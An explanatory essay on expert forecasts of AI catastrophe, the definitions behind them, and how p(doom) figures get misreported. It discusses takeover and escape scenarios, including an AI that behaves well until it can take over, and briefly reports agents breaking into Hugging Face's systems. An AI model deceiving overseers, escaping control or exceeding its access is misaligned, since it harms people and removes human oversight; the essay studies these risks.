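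In that wave, panellists again answered a question from mid-2025 about how much AI would have changed society by 2040. The scale places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are modest, and 11 per cent of participants lowered their forecasts by more than one level. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

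On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The median expert expected this length to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Experts also predicted that it would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was more than four-fifths of the increase experts had predicted by the end of the year.

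The panel's median answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a very good human professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median forecast for the year was 2050. Reporting this as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast, because it suggests at least an even chance.

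### Catastrophe with slow and rapid progress

In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe if AI progress to 2030 were slow and if it were rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10 per cent (about 800 million) of the people alive at the start of that period. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

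| Catastrophe caused by AI by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would be more dangerous because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether an AI catastrophe would become large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

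These conditional forecasts help show how much errors about AI progress should affect estimates of catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster accepts the medians for 2100 and, for simplicity, considers only the two scenarios. If she gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, her overall estimate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 per cent. If AI then improves faster than she expected and she raises that chance to 70 per cent, her estimate becomes 7.6 per cent, about double the first.

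Even if she became certain of rapid progress, her estimate would rise only to 10 per cent. Errors about progress therefore can't explain most of the gap between the sceptics, at 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group, at 20 per cent. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises, for example, expected powerful AI but thought people would contain the damage. Forecasters who badly underestimate progress could still be right about how dangerous AI would be at a given level of capability.

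The errors are a reason for some caution, though, because a forecaster who underestimates AI's abilities may also underestimate the harm those abilities could do to people. The slow scenario also looks increasingly out of date, since AI could already complete three-hour software tasks in May 2026, so the higher of the two sets of estimates is now more relevant.

The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on the same scale from any cause. With rapid AI progress, the median expert gave 15 per cent by 2100, compared with 10 per cent for one caused by AI. When the institute calculated AI's share of this risk for each expert separately, the median was 67 per cent with rapid progress and about 30 per cent with slow progress. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming part of every route to catastrophe, including war and pandemics. In their view, almost any disaster might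 eventually count as caused by AI, just as almost any disaster today involves electricity.

Superforecasters are less sceptical about smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62 per cent and the median member of the public gave 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Experts thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 16 per cent by that year.

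In a separate forecast, experts and superforecasters gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released both models, but it shows that a government can act quickly once it decides to.

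A question about democracy comes closer to measuring rule by a small group than these death tolls, none of which measures loss of control. Of the ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classes only China and Russia as authoritarian. The median expert expected about the same number in 2040, but put the chance that at least two of the other eight would join them at roughly 25 per cent if AI progresses rapidly. Those who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

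### The Delphi study of 24 risks

A *Delphi study* is a survey in several anonymous rounds, in which experts see the others' answers and reasons and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for people to defer to a famous colleague. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries, who considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to 2030.

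The experts gave their first ratings and reasons in September 2025. In October and November they saw the distribution of everyone's answers, along with other experts' comments and summaries of those comments, and could change their ratings. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds.

Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy. The researchers invited 826 people, either directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them took part. Others came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form, so people who were already worried may have been more likely to join. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject and that these experts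 had no proven record as forecasters.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues described the second scenario only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

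| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

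Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of catastrophic harm of at least 10 per cent. With mitigations, they still put five above 10 per cent and all 24 at 5 per cent or more. These percentages are means, so a minority of very worried experts can raise them considerably. The experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to most of the risks, but held the developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for reducing them.

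### What "catastrophic" covers

These percentages are much higher than the panel's for the same period, mainly because "catastrophic" covers far smaller events here. The scale had ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, environmental damage and loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech explains that experts who thought a risk could cause several kinds of harm were to rate it by whichever kind reached the highest level. An event therefore counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, or if it cost $100 billion and killed nobody.

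That is an enormous sum for a company, but only about 0.1 per cent of what the world produces in a year. The researchers first set the limit at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

The experts' comments show that a "catastrophe" could be quite ordinary. One pointed out that a million software engineers losing $100,000 salaries for a year would reach the $100 billion threshold, even in a future that was good for society overall. Another treated $20 billion a year of AI-assisted scams as catastrophic, apparently because the losses would reach the threshold in five years. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime, with or without AI, to the FBI in 2025.

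The expert panel's estimates depend heavily on how much harm an event must cause to count. The panel's median probability that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 was between 0.08 and 1 per cent, depending on AI progress. For an event that killed 50 people or cost $100 billion, its medians implied a probability of about 16 per cent by 2031, which is close to the Delphi figures for several single risks. The comparison is rough, because the panel's question covered one event, while some Delphi experts added up losses over five years and could also count harms such as a global loss of privacy. But it suggests that the two groups disagree much less than their headline numbers imply.

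Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, and cite American dam safety guidelines. The comparison is strong for the experts who had a million deaths in mind, but much weaker for those who were thinking of scams or lost wages.

The 24 percentages also can't be added to give a total risk from AI, because the same event can fall under several headings. The six business-as-usual figures in the table alone add up to about 107 per cent, which is impossible for a probability. If criminals used an AI system to design a biological weapon, that could count as both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and competition between developers might be why the system was available.

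Multiplying the probabilities does not solve the problem either. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If a single underlying event accounted for all of them, the chance would be 10 per cent. The true relationship lies between these extremes, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts about it. Different experts also rated different risks, so the full list does not represent any one person's beliefs.

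Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a summary by one of the study's researchers, also pointed out that experts estimated the likelihood of harm from each risk, but not the likelihood of similar harm without AI. If AI becomes part of nearly everything, people may associate it with disasters that would have happened anyway. The experts also answered a separate question about catastrophes from any cause, which partly addresses this problem, but their answers don't show how many of those catastrophes AI would make more likely.

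### Loss of agency and overreliance

Two of the 24 risks are close to the argument that people could lose control by depending on machines. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" includes people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control. "Overreliance and unsafe use" means trusting or depending on AI too much, for example by following its advice in a medical emergency. In all, 127 experts said they knew about the first subject and 111 about the second.

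With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was between 5 and 10 per cent for both. One expert, who gave loss of agency 10 per cent without mitigations and 5 per cent with them, explained that cheap measures seldom address gradual disempowerment. Others had different harms in mind. One gave a 10 per cent chance of severe harm partly because dependence on chatbots for emotional support might lead to more suicides. The group's figure combines such judgements, so it does not estimate the chance that humanity loses control.

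Experts also disagree about whether delegation weakens people's judgement. In the panel's eighth wave, 58 per cent of experts expected AI to make Americans better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among the public, 37 per cent expected this and 39 per cent expected people to get worse. An expert who thinks AI improves people's decisions may see little danger in relying on it, even if people could no longer manage without it.

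Overreliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks for expected severity, but 8th when all the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Part of the difference may arise because only people who claimed knowledge of overreliance rated its severity, whereas everyone could choose it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own field may be especially prominent in their minds, or that experts worry about harms the scale does not capture well.

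There is good reason to suspect the latter, because the scale has detailed thresholds for deaths, power cuts and lost money, but none for lost skills or for the ability to run an institution without AI. Saeri and colleagues also note that people may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the catastrophic level than a gradual social change doing so. One expert wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", and is very hard to reverse once institutions have adopted it.

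The five-year limit makes this kind of harm even harder to record. An expert who chose loss of agency as a top concern feared that people would come to depend on millions of AI agents too heavily to turn them off, much as Kaczynski's passage predicts. The expert thought the best chance to prevent the worst outcomes might fall within the next five years, though the outcomes themselves could come later. If a town's last trained waterworks operator retires in 2029 and the software works perfectly until 2030, the scale would record no damage, even though the town can no longer run the plant without the software.

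## Numbers that individuals state in public, and how they are reported

Most people who hear a probability of AI catastrophe hear it from a single well-known person rather than a panel or survey. People who give a number in an interview or social media post seldom define the event, and reporters often supply the missing definition.

### What six people have said

The table gives estimates as close to the speakers' own words as possible, with a blank where they did not specify something.

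| Speaker | Estimate | Event | Time span | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI systems "will take over" | | 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | Perhaps ten years or less | September 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% | A catastrophic outcome | | 2023 |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | | 2025 |
| Yann LeCun | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | | | 2026 |
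| Eliezer Yudkowsky | | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superhuman AI | | 2025 |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | September 2026 |

In an interview quoted by Fortune, Hinton called his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover a "wild guess", and thought the true figure was very likely above 1 per cent and below 99. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he gave the same estimate on CNN in August 2026 and said that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". A month later he told the BBC that 1 per cent would be a silly answer. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) that he once expected 30 to 50 years to pass before such a disaster could happen, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer.

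It is unclear whether Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent is the chance of an AI takeover or of human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes it as the chance that AI causes human extinction, but people could survive a takeover. Hinton may think a takeover would almost always end in extinction, or reporters may have replaced one with the other.

Bengio gave his figure to the Australian broadcaster ABC in 2023. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which he led, gives no overall probability. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include disasters from which humanity would recover. Yudkowsky's entry is the title claim of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lists of p(doom) figures often also credit him with a number. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gives his figure as more than 95 per cent but cites no source.

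Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is the only one of the six who stated a number, an event and a time span together. His estimate is at least twice the 5 per cent median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, even though the survey question was broader, with no deadline and severe disempowerment also counted.

Others soon gave higher figures. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent, without giving a date. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the risk at one in three within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*. Turner added that "it depends on what we do next", so the estimate includes a guess about how governments and companies will behave.

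### A resignation and a reply

Hubinger gave his figure in reply to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just quit. Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, posted on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

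Coxon gave no probability. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his argument that the companies' safety work could not withstand competitive pressure, though he did not call that work fake. In his account, researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a rival to go faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

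That night Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years, and that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces all three posts.

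Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low. This agrees with Anthropic's August risk report, which covered only the models it had in July. Hubinger was worried about much more capable successors. He didn't explain how they would kill everyone, according to a BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

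Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days. Over the preceding summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so the idea of AI escaping control no longer sounded like fiction. The number also reached politics. Gaydio, a British radio station, reported that the former minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger the day after the posts, in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI.

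Some critics wanted evidence more than numbers. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon named no project to stop, no law to pass and no decision that had gone wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doubted that agents built on language models could become superintelligent. He thought the real danger came from a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days unsupervised, and he wanted companies to stop developing them. A government could act on that proposal without deciding whether the chance of extinction is 10 per cent or zero. But if Newport is wrong about what agents can become, stopping that one class might not be enough.

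### Statements without a number

In May 2023 the founders of the main companies building advanced AI, among others, signed a one-sentence statement that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of AI causing human extinction, as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. *Experts are highly concerned* quotes it in full. The statement gives no probability, and someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent could sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 50 per cent, since few people would ignore a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies.

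*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, had 1,171 signatories at one count and more than 1,300 by September, all from leading AI companies. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI which automates AI research will improve too fast for people to understand or control, but the statement doesn't mention extinction. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" such research.

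The 2023 statement names a catastrophe but includes no particular request for action. The 2026 statement proposes a fairly specific action and is vague about the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Neither shows how worried the signatories are. In the personal comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, one OpenAI employee describes "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, writes of "the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

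Reporters can also change the meaning of these statements. Maxwell writes that the July signatories urged the government to develop measures that "would deliberately slow" AI. They actually asked for the *ability* to slow it, which someone could support while hoping never to use it.

People can also follow changes in someone's view more easily from numbers than from signed statements. If Hubinger says 5 per cent next year, people will know that he has become less worried, and they can ask him why. They can't learn from a 2023 signature what the signatory thinks in 2026.

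### "By 2030"

Shendruk, who writes the newsletter Not-Ship, quoted Hubinger's post accurately, including the words "within the next decade". A few lines later she described the estimate as a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI "will destroy us by 2030", although a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036.

The confusion probably arose because Coxon and Hubinger used "decade" for different periods. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030, and he gave no number. Hubinger's number was for the next ten years. Anyone who reads the posts together can easily attach Hubinger's number to Coxon's date. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) made the same mistake in its headline, and put humanity's odds of still existing in 2030 at almost 90 per cent.

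The mistake makes the estimate much more alarming. If the danger were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would mean about 4 per cent by the end of 2030, while a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22 per cent over ten years. But if Hubinger expects the most dangerous systems to arrive in the 2030s, his figure for 2030 could be well below 4 per cent.

Other reports made smaller changes that understated the figure or misstated whose view it was. Maxwell's headline gives "10%" without the "more than", though someone who believed 40 per cent could truthfully say "more than 10". 凤凰网 credited Hubinger's figure to Coxon. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* described the warning as being about what "his company believes". Hubinger did write "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone, but he wrote "I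 personally think" about the number.

### A median that became a verdict

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported on the 2023 survey by AI Impacts. The median answer was 5 per cent, but the question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher who gave extinction 0.5 per cent and permanent disempowerment 4.5 per cent would have answered 5 per cent, so the figure in the headline would be ten times that person's estimate of extinction.

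The article's first sentence also gives 5 per cent as the chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the survey had a separate question about losing control of AI, for which the median answer was 10 per cent.

The headline also presents the median answer as a consensus, although the researchers' answers varied widely. "Half of AI researchers put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 per cent or more" would have been accurate and only a little longer.

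### A vote share that became a probability

The mistake about the expert panel began with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the panel. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to its panellists and asked them to predict what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario was the closest to reality. On average, the experts predicted that 23 per cent would choose the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this predicted share as a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress.

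A predicted share of votes is different from a probability of winning. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote may be almost sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panellist who is certain that 23 out of every 100 colleagues will choose "rapid" should answer 23 per cent, even though she is certain that most will choose something else. Another panellist might see a 23 per cent chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77 per cent chance that nobody will. His average prediction is also 23 per cent, but he takes rapid progress much more seriously, and the published figure does not show this difference.

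A smaller problem was that a scenario can be the closest of three to reality without being very close, so even a true probability of "best match" would not be the probability that the scenario happens.

Readers pointed out both problems in November 2025. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The panel later estimated the risk of catastrophe separately for slow and rapid progress. Anyone who combined those estimates by treating 23 per cent as the chance of rapid progress would get a total that looks precise but is based on a misreading of that figure.

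### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that even an accurately reported number may be a poor guide to policy. They accept that evidence of an existential risk may come too late to be useful, but governments have to choose which dangers to prepare for, and they spend little on some, such as an alien invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor find no sound basis for estimating the probability of extinction from AI. There are no similar past events to count, and nobody has a well-tested theory of AI to calculate from, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path. A forecaster's good record on elections and oil prices doesn't show that they can predict a unique catastrophe.

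They conclude that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches "more credible than yours or ours or anyone else's". A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and "an expert feels that it is 10 per cent" is not such a reason. Gold (2026) adds in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the public mistakes a figure from Anthropic's head of alignment science for an expert measurement.

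Harford, an economist and columnist, doubts that exchanging p(doom) figures does much to help people make better decisions. People also make predictions to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation, he says. He tells the story of a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even if the forecast was perfectly accurate, the planners could not have learned from it that much of that power would be in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, people could not tell from a correct p(doom) of 10 per cent whether to guard against engineered viruses, escaped agents or a ruler with an army of drones.

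Harford is more interested in forecasts of smaller disasters, since people can check them. He describes a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which AI systems forecast harms of increasing size, beginning with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. Accurate forecasts of small disasters would be some reason to trust the forecasts of large ones, but only if large disasters come about in much the same way. That would not be true of an AI that behaved well until it could take over, because it would cause few small accidents first.

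Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against treating p(doom) as a measurement. They do not show that the risk is small, and their argument applies equally to anyone who confidently puts it at 0.01 per cent. Shendruk goes further and calls the numbers meaningless, but readers can learn from Hubinger's post that someone who knows Anthropic's work well would not be very surprised if it ended in disaster. That is a reason to ask him what he has seen, but not to use his 10 per cent in a cost-benefit calculation.

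### Deciding with rough probabilities

One argument for using rough probabilities is that governments must decide anyway, and a government that does nothing because nobody can measure the risk is acting as though the risk were low. Many decisions also don't need a precise number. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports an example that Hinton gave after Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure for the risk had no basis in science. Hinton described a car with a 10 per cent chance of rolling over. Nobody would get in, whether the chance was really 5 per cent or 20. He said he was not predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen.

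The car is an easy case because people give up little by staying out of it. Slowing AI could delay new medicines, and a country that slowed alone might fall behind a less careful one.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains why he joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Gowers had worried more about climate change, and he joined partly because he didn't know how worried he ought to be about AI. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

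This calculation doesn't require a p(doom), only an estimate of how much the work reduces the risk. With about 8.2 billion people alive, cutting the risk from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent saves about 8.2 million lives in expectation, and so does cutting it from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. This holds only if the "0.1 per cent" means a tenth of a percentage point. If mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of a 10 per cent risk, they would save about 820,000 lives in expectation, a tenth as many.

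The same reasoning applies to a government. Suppose a country of 60 million people is considering a safety rule that would cost £6 billion, and its officials value preventing one death at £2 million. Preventing the death of everyone in the country would then be worth £120 trillion, so the rule is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent would support the rule if it removed at least one two-thousandth of the danger, while someone who thinks the risk is 0.1 per cent would want it to remove at least a twentieth. Both might well support it, even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred.

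But nobody can tell whether a rule like this one lowers the risk of extinction by one in 20,000, by one in a million, or not at all. When the stakes are this high, a tiny guessed reduction can justify almost any expense. Such guesses can also justify opposite policies. An official who thought the rule would help a reckless foreign company take the lead could guess that it *raised* the risk by one in 20,000. A better estimate of p(doom) would not settle whether the rule makes people safer or less safe.

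Rough probabilities are therefore most useful for supporting measures that take few resources and are unlikely to backfire, such as research, testing and incident reporting. They give much weaker support to measures that take a lot of resources and could make things worse. Gowers's own decision, to give some of his time to finding out more, was of the first kind. He says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view.

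Gowers also describes arguments about AI as having layers, with obvious objections at the bottom, then common replies, then answers to those replies. His main objection in January 2025 was that AI would need to want things before it could want to kill people. He now thinks that people who have studied the subject would roll their eyes at this, and he asks sceptics at least to learn the replies. His advice is useful whatever someone's initial estimate of the risk, though it applies equally to believers who haven't read the best critics.

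### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

Speakers may also have motives for giving a high or low number. Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Hubinger posted weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and many people saw his post as "fear marketing". High estimates can also attract readers to authors and donations to safety organisations.

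But a company about to sell shares also has good reason to keep its staff quiet. The Information reported that the warning might complicate the sale. Warnings that a product could kill people don't usually make investors pay more. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. Outsiders can't check this, but if it is true, public estimates from inside the companies understate what these people believe.

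Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, according to Forlini, so he was not trying to raise their price. Huang, who dismisses Hinton's figure, sells chips to AI companies, and LeCun has his own AI company. These interests are a reason to ask each of them for arguments, but readers can't tell from them in which direction, or by how much, to correct a number.

Disinterested people can also be wrong. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI, and he seems to have less to gain than most from frightening or reassuring anyone, but he calls his own estimate a gut feeling.
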